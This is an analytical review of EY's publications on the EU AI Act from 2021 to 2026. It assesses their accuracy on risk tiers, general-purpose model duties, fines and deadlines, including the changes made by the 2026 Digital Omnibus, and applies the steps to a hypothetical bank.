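# EY's guidance and publications on the EU AI Act

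## What is the EU AI Act, and what has EY published about it?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024. It sets duties for companies and public bodies that develop, sell or use AI systems in the EU, and it also applies to organisations elsewhere if people in the EU use the output of their systems. EY (Ernst & Young) is one of the Big Four accounting and consulting networks. EY firms have explained the law to clients since 2021, when it was still a proposal, in texts that range from a 17-page policy paper to an alert of fewer than 400 words.

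### The law in outline

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. The final text appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 12 July 2024. Because the Act is a regulation and not a directive, it applies directly in all 27 member states without first being written into national law.

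Two years later the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Among other changes, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so accounts of the Act from before that summer are partly out of date.

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity. For example, a company that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and a bank that uses the software to screen applicants is a deployer. Importers, distributors and manufacturers of products that contain AI have their own duties.

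How heavy the duties are depends on what a system is for, and much less on the technology inside it. Four levels of risk appear on the European Commission's *AI Act* page:

- Unacceptable risk: nine banned practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth, a ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, came in with the Digital Omnibus, which set 2 December 2026 as its starting date.
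- High risk: uses such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and robot-assisted surgery, which are lawful only under strict duties.
- Limited risk: chatbots, deepfakes and the like, where people must learn that they are dealing with AI.
- Minimal or no risk: everything else, such as spam filters, for which the Act adds no requirements.

An AI system can qualify as high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one. It can also qualify if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring and credit scoring. These two categories have different deadlines.

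Large language models fit badly into a scheme like this because the same model can suggest a recipe or rank job applicants, so there is no single use to assess. The Act therefore has a separate chapter that regulates general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this chapter. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the Parliament and the Council added it during the negotiations, and it covers models such as OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and those of the French company Mistral. Every provider of such a model has some documentation duties, and providers of the most capable models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk, have further duties. A hiring tool built on a general-purpose model is still an AI system in its own right, and the four levels apply to it.

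### EY and its member firms

EY refers to the member firms of Ernst & Young Global Limited, a UK company limited by guarantee, according to EY UK's (2025) annual transparency report. The global company has no clients. The standard wording in EY's publications states that each member firm is a separate legal entity and that the firms do not practise law where local rules forbid it (EY, 2020). In some countries that allow it, EY also sells legal services, for example through Ernst & Young Abogados in Madrid and EY Law in Belgium.

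In a press release, EY (2025) reported combined revenue of US$53.2 billion for the fiscal year to June 2025: 17.9 billion from assurance (mostly audit), 16.4 billion from consulting, 12.7 billion from tax, and the rest from strategy and transactions. Bramwell (2026), in *EY Global Revenue Grows to $57 Billion in FY 2026*, gives a total of about $57 billion for fiscal 2026 and ranks EY as the third-largest accounting firm in the world.

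This structure largely explains why so many parts of EY write about the AI Act. Each national firm writes for its own clients, and the work may fall to its lawyers, tax practice or cybersecurity consultants. The global organisation publishes separately. Nobody appears to update the older national pages when the law changes, and several still describe the Act as forthcoming.

### The publications, 2021 to 2026

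The earliest publication is a legal article, *EU Draft Regulation for Regulating AI* (Escribano, 2021). Blanca Escribano, a lawyer at Ernst & Young Abogados, wrote it for the International Bar Association little more than three months after the Commission's proposal appeared. In about 1,200 words and sixteen notes, it covers the draft's scope, risk groups, fines and data requirements. It follows the draft's vocabulary, so what the final Act calls a "deployer" is still a "user". It does not cover general-purpose models because the proposal had no chapter on them.

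Escribano points out that a company can become the provider of an AI system it didn't build if it puts its own name on it, changes the system's intended purpose or modifies it substantially. This is still among the easiest things for a buyer of AI to get wrong. Escribano expected the law in about two years, but it took three.

EY published its first global paper on the Act, *Political agreement reached on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, on 10 December 2023, two days after the political deal. The 15-page paper addresses business leaders "in the EU and beyond". It gives an overview for people who need to know whether the law concerns them, with a short list of first steps near the front.

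EY published before the Act's final text was public, so it could not quote the Act's definition of an AI system. It used the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), on which the negotiators had based theirs. The definition of a general-purpose model came from a compromise proposal of 6 December. For the high-risk uses, EY worked from a negotiating draft of 24 October. EY warned on the first page that some technical points were "still subject to finalization", and it marked the date for the rules on general-purpose models "tbc".

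EY's Belgian firm covered the same deal in a short client alert, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. It is headed "Tax Alert", presumably after the mailing list, although it doesn't discuss tax. The alert summarizes the main points of the agreement for companies and refers readers who want more detail to the digital law experts at EY Law. Its wording is a little loose, since it lists "providers, deployers, and users" as if they were three groups, when "deployer" is the newer word for "user".

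EY Switzerland's web page *The EU AI Act* is undated, but it must come from the months before the Act took force, since EY writes there that this is due in the second or third quarter of 2024. EY addresses the page to companies outside the EU and explains that the Act applies to a Swiss provider or deployer whose system produces output intended for use in the EU. In a passage on banks and insurers, EY notes that many already keep a register of their statistical models and suggests that they extend it to AI. The page also includes a downloadable brochure.

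On 12 July 2024, the day the Act appeared in the Official Journal, EY published *The European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a revision of its December 2023 global paper. It has 17 pages and keeps the earlier paper's document number and most of its text. EY mainly updated details it could not have known seven months earlier, replacing borrowed definitions with the Act's own and calendar quarters with exact dates. EY also added material on AI systems already on the market, codes of practice for general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers to adjust the law without a new vote on the whole Act.

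An appendix defines seven terms, from provider to operator. EY's definition of deployer leaves out the exception for personal, non-professional use, which Escribano had included three years before. A reader who took the definition literally would think that a private person chatting with an AI system at home had a deployer's duties.

Neither global paper names an author. Both include the sentence "This paper does not constitute legal advice" in their opening summary. It would be hard for a global EY paper to give legal advice, since some member firms practise law and others may not.

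Both papers have a page of contacts, which gives some idea of who was behind them. EY listed fourteen people in 2023 and thirteen in 2024. Seven people on each list have titles in public policy or regulation, headed by Shawn Maher, the global vice chair for public policy. The others come from the side of the business that works with clients. They include one leader each for AI consulting, AI assurance, data and AI, "trusted AI" and emerging technologies, and Peter Katko, the global digital law leader, who is the only lawyer by title. The chief technology officer was on the first list but not the second. The number of policy staff suggests that they drafted the papers, though EY does not say so. Many of the e-mail addresses belong to national firms, including the British, Belgian, German and Spanish ones, a small illustration of how the network operates.

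The 2024 paper appears to be the latest full account of the Act from EY's global organisation, but this is based on a short search, and a newer one may exist. If not, EY's most complete text on the Act predates the Digital Omnibus by two years, and some of its deadlines are out of date. The more recent texts come from EY's national firms and are either short or written for a particular group of readers.

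*Things you should know about the EU AI Act and data management*, from EY in Luxembourg, is undated. A link at the foot of the page leads to an article of 19 December 2024, which suggests late 2024 or later (though such links can change), but EY still writes that the Act is "set to become" the first comprehensive regulation of AI. The page focuses on data management, and EY's main example is a recruitment tool that learned from past hiring decisions and rejects good candidates because they attended the wrong universities. The page is for companies starting to prepare for the Act, and it is partly marketing, as it includes an account of EY's work for an international client.

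EY's publications have many authors and do not all count the Act's risk levels the same way. Escribano describes four groups, and EY Luxembourg describes four levels. The table in the global paper has three named tiers and splits the lowest into two, while EY's Swiss page describes a "three-tier" classification. The underlying rules are the same, so the differences do little harm, but a company that bases its internal categories on one EY text will find that they do not match the next.

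EY Bulgaria's alert, *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, dates from the summer of 2026, around the time many of the Act's rules began to apply on 2 August. It is the shortest of these publications. In it, EY gives the amended deadlines, reminds readers about fines and offers to help. That may be enough for a client who already knows the Act and wants to know what has changed. The alert cannot replace the 2024 paper, because it contains almost nothing on what a provider or deployer of a high-risk system has to do.

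The newest EY text found is *AI ACT生效* ("The AI Act takes effect"), which the business news site Yicai carried in Chinese on 11 September 2026. Its four named authors are consultants in risk, cybersecurity and privacy at EY's Chinese advisory firm, and they write for Chinese companies that sell into Europe. They start with the industries most likely to be affected, which are connected cars, household appliances and factory equipment. They explain that a carmaker takes on the duties of a provider for AI in its vehicles that serves as a safety component, such as automated parking or emergency braking.

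The Chinese article explains roles more clearly than the global papers do. It says that a company's role must be determined separately for each AI system, and that what a contract calls the company makes no difference to the regulator. It also uses the amended deadlines. A large part of the article then presents an EY software platform that sorts a client's AI products by role and risk and lists the duties for each. The closing disclaimer, which is broader than the one in the global papers, says that the article is general information and that readers should not rely on it as accounting, tax, legal or other professional advice.

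## How does EY explain the Act's rules, and is its account accurate?

EY's July 2024 paper gets the Act's structure and most of its detail right. It is weakest on the transparency rules and general-purpose AI models, where a client who acted on some passages would make mistakes. EY published the paper on the day the Act appeared in the Official Journal, so it is fair to judge it against the original text rather than the version amended in 2026.

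### Banned uses

EY's table has three risk tiers, while the Commission uses four. It puts chatbots and deepfakes under "minimal risk", in a separate row that mentions transparency duties. The substance matches the Commission's, but someone skimming the table for their own product could stop at the word "minimal" and miss those duties.

EY's 2024 list of banned uses covers all eight practices the Act banned that year (a ninth followed in 2026). It has seven bullet points because EY combines manipulation with the exploitation of vulnerable people. EY also describes the ban on predictive policing more carefully than in its December 2023 paper, where it said the ban covered any prediction of whether a person will offend. The 2024 version limits the ban to predictions from profiling or personality traits, and adds that police may still use AI to assess someone's involvement in a crime on the basis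 of verifiable facts.

The 2021 draft banned much less than the final Act. Escribano lists the draft's bans on manipulation, social scoring by public authorities and real-time biometric identification in public places. The draft required organisations that used emotion recognition to disclose it, whereas the final Act bans it in workplaces and schools.

### High-risk systems

EY explains both routes into the high-risk category, the one for regulated products and the one for uses listed in Annex III.

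For products, EY writes that a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of something that EU product law covers, and names twelve product groups, from lifts to medical devices. Article 6(1) also requires that the product need a conformity assessment by an outside body, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, which gives the wording from before the 2026 amendment. EY leaves out this second condition, although Escribano included it in a note three years earlier. A manufacturer relying on the 2024 paper would count some systems as high-risk that aren't, which would waste money but not break the law.

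A bigger problem is that five of the twelve groups (motor vehicles, agricultural vehicles, marine equipment, railways and civil aviation) belong to Section B of Annex I, which Article 2(2) exempts from nearly all of the Act's high-risk rules. Requirements for AI in a car are supposed to come through the EU's vehicle laws. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording. The Digital Omnibus changed some details of the paragraph, but the exemption dates from 2024. EY says only that "further obligations" may follow for sectors such as automotive and aviation, which sounds like extra duties on top of the Act's. A carmaker could spend a lot preparing for rules that don't apply to it directly.

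The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, and EY names all eight of its areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. EY reversed itself on one example that matters to banks. In 2023 it listed financial fraud detection as a high-risk use under law enforcement, but in 2024 it wrote, under essential services, that systems for detecting financial fraud are "specifically not included".

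Not every system in these areas is high-risk. EY lists four exceptions, up from three in 2023, for systems that pose no significant risk because they:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already done
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

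This matches Article 6(3), except that EY omits the last sentence, under which a system in an Annex III area is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it fits one of the exceptions.

This is probably the most serious omission in the paper. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their finances or performance at work. Suppose a company builds software that scores job applicants before a recruiter reads their files. Going by EY's list, the company could argue that this is only preparatory work, skip the conformity assessment and put the software on sale. But scoring applicants is profiling, so the exception doesn't apply. Hiring, lending and insurance pricing mostly involve evaluating individuals, so the exceptions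 help in fewer cases than a reader of EY's paper would expect.

EY tells providers who rely on an exception to document their reasoning, but it doesn't mention that Article 6(4), as it stood in 2024, also required them to register the system.

EY lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems as risk and quality management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, registration in an EU database, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Escribano's account of the 2021 draft already includes most of these duties, so a company that started preparing early would have wasted little work.

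After the sale, providers must also keep logs for at least six months, monitor the system, correct faults and report serious incidents. EY describes these incidents loosely, as "serious incidents and malfunctions that lead to breaches of fundamental rights". The Act's definition also covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, though few manufacturers would take EY's wording to mean that they need not report a death.

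EY lists fewer obligations for deployers. They must assign competent people to oversee the system, make sure the input data is relevant, keep the logs, tell the provider about serious incidents and inform people that a high-risk system may affect them. Some must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use the system. In 2023 EY said the assessment requirement applied to banks, insurers, hospitals and schools in general. The 2024 paper is more precise, and lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A bank therefore needs the assessment if it uses AI for credit scoring, but not simply because it is a bank.

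EY explains that the provider usually checks whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. A provider that follows harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU has approved for this purpose, also gets a presumption of conformity. EY says a notified body must do the assessment if product law already requires an outside check, or if the system is for biometric identification and the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards.

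In 2023 EY listed missing standards as a separate reason for an outside assessment, which would have sent far more companies to a notified body. It corrected the list in 2024 but didn't change a later passage that still makes self-assessment sound conditional on using standards, so the corrected list is the one to follow.

### Transparency duties and AI literacy

Emotion recognition is still legal in some settings, and EY writes that deployers must "inform and obtain the consent of" the people exposed to it. It says the same about biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical features. EY is wrong about consent. Article 50(3), on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires deployers to inform people and refers to EU data protection laws for the handling of their data. The Commission marks the passages that the Digital Omnibus changed, and this is not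 one of them, so the Act did not require consent in 2024 either. The Commission's published answers to questions about the Act also describe a duty to inform.

A client could easily act on this mistake by building consent screens that the AI Act doesn't require, or by dropping a lawful product because it has no practical way to collect consent. It might also assume that consent is all it needs. Consent is sometimes the way to meet the GDPR's separate conditions for biometric data, so EY's advice can lead to the right result for the wrong reason. The phrase was already in the December 2023 paper and may be left over from a negotiating draft. In 2021, Escribano had correctly described the duty as one of disclosure.

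The other two transparency duties EY lists, telling people they are talking to a chatbot and labelling deepfakes, are in the Act, but the paper omits two more. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The marking duty is the more serious omission, because it applies to any company that offers a generative tool under its own name.

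The paper also doesn't mention AI literacy. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI to work with it. The Digital Omnibus softened this, and companies must now take measures to support literacy, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duty still applies regardless of risk level. It covers even a company whose only AI is a scheduling tool, which is one of EY's examples of a system with "no additional AI Act requirements". The duty falls on the company rather than the system, but a client reading that line would conclude that it had nothing to do.

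### General-purpose models

EY divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers. The base tier contains every model that meets the definition. The upper tier contains models with systemic risk, which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

A model falls into the upper tier, at least provisionally, if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The total measures the computing used in training, which roughly indicates how capable the model is. The Commission can also place a model in this tier by decision if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. EY added that route to its guidance in 2024.

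All providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. EY notes that open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless they pose systemic risk, which matches the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Providers in the upper tier must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

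EY adds two more duties for the upper tier, and both need correcting. One is "adversarial training". The Act requires adversarial testing, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* shows. In testing, people attack a model to find out where it fails, while adversarial training uses such attacks to teach the model to resist them. EY's wording is loose, but an engineer would understand it because EY adds "red-teaming", the usual name for the testing, in brackets.

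The other is reporting the model's energy consumption, which EY lists as a requirement only for models with systemic risk. *Annex XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu puts it in Section 1, which applies to all providers. A provider whose model has no systemic risk would hand over incomplete documentation if it used EY's paper as a checklist. The gap is easy to fix, since a provider that doesn't know the figure may base it on the computing resources used.

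EY also misquotes the definition of systemic risk. In its version, a risk must have a significant impact because of the model's reach "and with" actual or foreseeable negative effects. The Act's wording is "or due to", so either the reach or the effects are enough. EY's quoted definition of a general-purpose model also differs slightly from the Act's. EY presumably copied both definitions from an earlier draft. Neither error is likely to change what a client does, because the computing threshold decides most cases.

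EY also confuses models with systems, which matters more in practice. The Act's separate two-tier scheme covers general-purpose models, but EY writes that it also covers "the systems built on these models". Articles 53 and 55 apply to providers of models, and a chatbot built on someone else's model keeps its own risk level. EY has far more clients that build such systems than clients that train large models, and those who rely on EY's description will look in the wrong chapter of the Act.

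### Fines

EY's texts give three versions of the fines because the law kept changing. The figures in the 2024 paper are correct. In December 2023, EY listed the fine for misleading the authorities as 1.5% of turnover, but the final Act sets it at 1%. EY also listed no fine for providers of general-purpose models at that time.

| Breach | 2021 draft, according to Escribano | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
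| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €35 million or 7% |
| Data governance | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Other high-risk duties | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties for general-purpose models | No such duties | €15 million or 3% |

These are maximum fines, and for larger companies the higher of the two amounts applies. Escribano wrongly calls the €10 million a minimum. The biggest change since 2021 concerns data governance. Escribano devoted a section to it and reasoned that the draft's highest fine, which applied to breaches of the data governance rules, showed how much the quality of training data mattered. In the final Act, data governance is one of a provider's ordinary duties, which carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Springlex's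 *Article 99 Penalties*, an online copy of the text. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fell from €60 million to €30 million.

The middle row of EY's table mentions high-risk systems and general-purpose models but omits the transparency duties in Article 50. Breaching those duties can also lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3%, according to the European Union's *Article 99* (2024). A company that runs only a chatbot could read the whole table and think it faced no fine.

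Below the table, EY writes that national authorities will determine the fines. But the European Commission determines the fines for general-purpose models, under the separate rules on its *Article 101* page. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists these fines separately in its chart of penalties.

This changes the amounts. EY tells small and medium-sized companies that the lower of the two figures applies to them, but that rule is in Article 99 and covers only the fines in that article. By EY's account, a start-up that trains its own general-purpose model and has a turnover of €10 million could pay at most 3% of turnover, or €300,000. Under Article 101 the higher figure applies, so the ceiling is €15 million, though the start-up is unlikely to pay anything near that because the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. Article 101 also sets the same 3% ceiling for giving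 the Commission misleading information, where a reader of EY's table would expect 1%.

### The Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines

EY's 2024 paper describes each duty for general-purpose models in one line. Much of the detail came a year later. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025, after consultation with more than 1,400 stakeholders, according to Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission confirmed its approval of the Code on 1 August and also issued guidelines that summer. Baker McKenzie's *General purpose AI obligations* (2025) explains that the Code offers specific measures providers can take, while the guidelines interpret the obligations.

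The Code is voluntary and has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter covers the documentation that providers must give to the authorities and to companies building on their models (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025, hosted on an Italian banking-law site).

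A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the Code until harmonised standards exist. A provider that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. EY anticipated this in 2024, although one passage mentions only providers of models with systemic risk, while Article 53(4) lets all providers of general-purpose AI models rely on the Code.

For most companies the guidelines matter more than the Code, because they help decide who is a provider. EY's base tier contains "models meeting the GPAI definition", but a company may not know whether its model meets that definition. The guidelines give a numerical test, under which a model counts if it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations to train and can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. That is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic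 risk, which the Commission says is under review.

The guidelines also cover fine-tuning, where a company trains an existing model further on its own data. EY's paper does not discuss it, so a cautious reader might not realize that adapting a model usually doesn't bring all the duties of the firm that built it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify a model become providers of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases.

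The public summary of training content now also has a template. According to the European Commission, rightsholders will get descriptions of both public and private datasets and a list of all the large publicly available ones. This is much more specific than the "detailed summaries" in EY's paper.

A short search turned up no EY text on the Code or the guidelines, though one may exist.

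## What does EY tell companies to do, and by when?

EY's practical advice fits into five steps, which take up about half a page of the July 2024 paper. EY tells companies to:

1. list every AI system they have developed or use, or may do in future, and determine which of them the Act covers
2. sort those systems by risk, identify the requirements for each, and take banned ones out of service
3. work out where the company stands in each value chain (the firms that build, sell and use a system) and which duties follow
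4. consider other risks and opportunities, such as overlapping laws or regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision
5. plan and put in place governance, risk management, quality management, monitoring and documentation.

These steps barely changed between EY's global papers of December 2023 and July 2024. Steps 1, 3 and 4 are worded identically in both. In step 2, the later paper added the February 2025 deadline for withdrawing banned systems, and in step 5, a reminder of the phased timetable. The core of the advice dates back to 2021, when Escribano recommended that organisations at least identify and classify their AI systems well in advance. This general advice has stayed valid longer than EY's dates because it depends little on the details of the law.

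EY's Swiss firm gives more practical advice on the first step, recommending a "model repository" that covers AI systems in use, in development or about to be bought. A company without one can start from its software catalogue or, failing that, survey its business units. Either method will probably miss some systems, because a catalogue may not show that a supplier has added AI to a product the company already had, and surveys only work if staff recognise AI when they use it.

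A second Swiss page, EY's *EU AI Act readiness*, lists what should accompany the register: governance with policies and design standards, resource management, a risk and control framework, data management and secure architecture. EY gives these only as headings and doesn't describe any controls.

### The steps applied to a bank

Suppose a bank with a yearly turnover of €2 billion has three AI systems. It bought a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs, built its own model for scoring consumer loans, and hired a contractor to build a customer chatbot, which has run under the bank's name since 2025.

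| | CV-ranking tool | Credit-scoring model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's role | Deployer | Provider and deployer | Provider |
| Risk level | High | High | Limited |
| Main duties | Human oversight, relevant input data, logs, informing applicants | All provider duties, including documentation, conformity assessment and registration; fundamental rights impact assessment | Telling customers that they are talking to AI; marking generated text in machine-readable form |
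| Deadline | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking if already on the market |
| Maximum fine | €60 million | €60 million | €60 million |

The bank can use the deadlines to decide where to start, but not the fine, which is the same in each column because 3% of the bank's turnover is more than the fixed amount of €15 million. The chatbot has the lowest risk level of the three, so a bank that worked down EY's risk table from the top would reach it last, even though it is the only one whose specific duties already apply.

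The bank's role, which EY leaves until step 3, affects the workload at least as much as the risk level does. The CV tool and the credit model are both high-risk, but the vendor does most of the work for the CV tool, while the bank does nearly all of it for the credit model. If the bank substantially modified the CV tool, for example by rebuilding it around its own hiring records, it would become the provider of that tool too.

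EY also advises companies to check whether a low-risk system is still low-risk after any change. For example, if the bank let its chatbot assess loan applicants, the chatbot would become high-risk because it would be doing credit scoring.

The high-risk rules don't apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the December 2027 deadline unless its design later changes significantly. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarifies that the relevant date is when the first unit of the same type and model reached the market. The bank could therefore buy an exempt CV tool in 2028 if the vendor had sold the same design since 2026. Vendors update such software often, though, so the exemption may not last. The bank's own credit model would stay exempt until a significant redesign, but it is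 less clear whether routine retraining on new data would count as one. In 2024 EY explained that significant changes bring an older system under the Act, but its five steps for companies don't include recording when a system entered service.

Even step 1 can raise a legal question, because some credit scorecards only add up fixed points for income, debts and so on, and may not be AI systems. EY explains that an AI system must be able to infer, which goes beyond basic data processing. The European Commission has published guidelines on the definition.

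At step 4, the bank would turn to the GDPR, which often requires a separate impact assessment. Under the Omnibus, the bank can reuse relevant parts of that assessment in its fundamental rights impact assessment. The bank may also now use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to test its credit model for bias before the high-risk rules apply, but only if other data won't do and strict safeguards are in place.

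### Inventories and classification

A company can't classify systems it doesn't know about, so EY is right to start with the inventory. Classification is harder. The best-known figures come from appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), a German study of more than 100 AI systems in company functions. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40%, so the share of high-risk systems in the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included uses in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

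These figures are out of date because appliedAI worked from the three drafts then under negotiation, before lawmakers added the exceptions in Article 6(3). The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* lists other limits, including that the systems come mainly from industry and that the sample leans towards Germany and the EU. Some classifications were unclear because the researchers had too little information about the system, and a company will have the same problem if its inventory lacks detail about its AI systems.

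Classification is still not simple under the Act's final text. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, examine how practitioners apply the Act's risk levels and describe the work as complex and requiring legal, technical and domain expertise. At the bank, a lawyer, a data scientist and someone from HR would have to agree on what the CV tool does.

The Commission has since published much more detailed guidance than EY's. Its 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk classification are, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, its most detailed material on the subject so far. The draft includes the Commission's interpretation of key terms, examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk, and advice on the exceptions, including the profiling rule that EY's paper omits. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

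According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026. A final version does not seem to have appeared yet. The Commission also offers a quick checklist and summaries for each of the eight sensitive areas. Even in draft, this material is more useful for step 2 than the one-line examples in EY's paper.

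EY doesn't specify what an inventory entry should contain, who should own it, how often to update it or who decides a disputed classification. It also gives no criteria for borderline cases. The Swiss page tells companies to "assign responsibility" but not to whom. The bank example suggests a minimum set of fields:

- the system's purpose, and whether it evaluates individuals
- who built it, and under whose name it runs
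- when that type and model first entered the EU market or service, and any design changes since
- whether it talks to people or generates content.

A short overview has no room for a full template, but a list like this would have fitted.

### Deadlines then and now

Most of EY's dates were reasonable when it published them. The table compares them with the law as it stands in December 2026.

| Rules | Escribano, August 2021 | EY, December 2023 | EY, July 2024 | Law now |
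|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | About 2025 | Q4 2024–Q1 2025 | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025; ninth ban 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | No such rules | Q2–Q3 2025 (tbc) | 2 August 2025; older models 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | About 2025 | Q2–Q3 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026; marking by older generative systems 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | About 2025 | Q2–Q3 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
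| High-risk products (Annex I) | About 2025 | Q2–Q3 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems for public authorities | – | – | 31 December 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The AI literacy duty, which the 2024 paper omits, has applied since 2 February 2025.

EY's date for public authorities was wrong from the start. Article 111, as amended and reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, so a supplier that planned around EY's date would be five months late. White & Case (2024) gave the August date in the same month as EY's paper, so the Omnibus did not introduce it. EY may have confused this deadline with the one for AI components of the EU's own large IT systems in the area of freedom, security and justice, which Steptoe gives as 31 December 2030.

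EY also misstates which systems get the extra time. The extension covers systems put on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, but EY describes them as systems that were on the market before the Act entered into force in August 2024. A company that first sold its software to a ministry in 2025 therefore also has until 2030, although EY's paper implies that it doesn't.

Some of EY's older web pages are much further out of date. In September 2026, EY still described the Act on its Swiss page as forthcoming, with full compliance due 24 months after it enters into force. An old high-risk deadline does limited harm, since it only makes a company prepare too early. The readiness page is worse because a visitor could have concluded that there was no law yet, a year after the first bans took effect. In February 2026, EY still wrote there that the Act "will be adopted shortly" and gave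 the maximum fine from the 2021 draft.

### The Digital Omnibus and EY's alert

The Omnibus came into force six days before the original deadline for high-risk uses. According to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. EY had warned in 2024 that the standards might not be ready in time.

The amendments also stop treating AI that only adds convenience or improves performance as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery moves to the group of products that the Act leaves mostly to sector laws. Relief for small companies now extends to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. These firms may use simplified documentation and face lower caps on fines.

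Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. That is fair for hiring and credit scoring, where the main duties remain and only the date has moved, but less so for manufacturers, because the narrower definition of a safety component takes some of their systems out of the high-risk category.

EY Bulgaria's alert gives the new dates correctly, including the extra four months for marking AI-generated content. EY also notes that member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set up a regulatory sandbox. The alert is less reliable on which products with high-risk AI must comply with the Act by 2 August 2028. It lists medical devices, machinery and vehicles, but only medical devices clearly belong there. Vehicles were already under their own laws, and the Omnibus has just moved machinery under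 its own rules too. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by the same date, so the alert gives machine builders the right deadline but points them to the Act instead of those rules.

The alert doesn't mention the ninth ban, on child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images made without consent, which came from the same regulation. The ban covers systems built to produce such material, as well as general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. A company that offers an image tool may therefore need filters, refusal training or abuse detection. Companies that merely use such a tool break the ban only if they use it to make the prohibited material.

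EY quotes the Act's highest fine in the alert but doesn't mention the one new rule that carries it. However, the alert is very short, and few of EY's Bulgarian clients are likely to sell the image generators that the rule covers.

### Preparing now or waiting for standards

Since 2021, EY has urged companies to prepare early. In the Bulgarian alert, EY calls the postponed deadlines "a clear signal to begin preparing now". EY's best argument, made on the Swiss readiness page, is that compliance often costs more once a system is running than during its design.

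Companies have a reasonable case for waiting. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes slow progress on standards and guidelines, and delays in setting up national authorities. More guidance is coming, including advice on combining the Act with product laws, which the Commission must publish by 1 August 2027. A company that finished all its high-risk paperwork for August 2026 spent the money sixteen months early, and may have to redo some of the paperwork when the standards are published.

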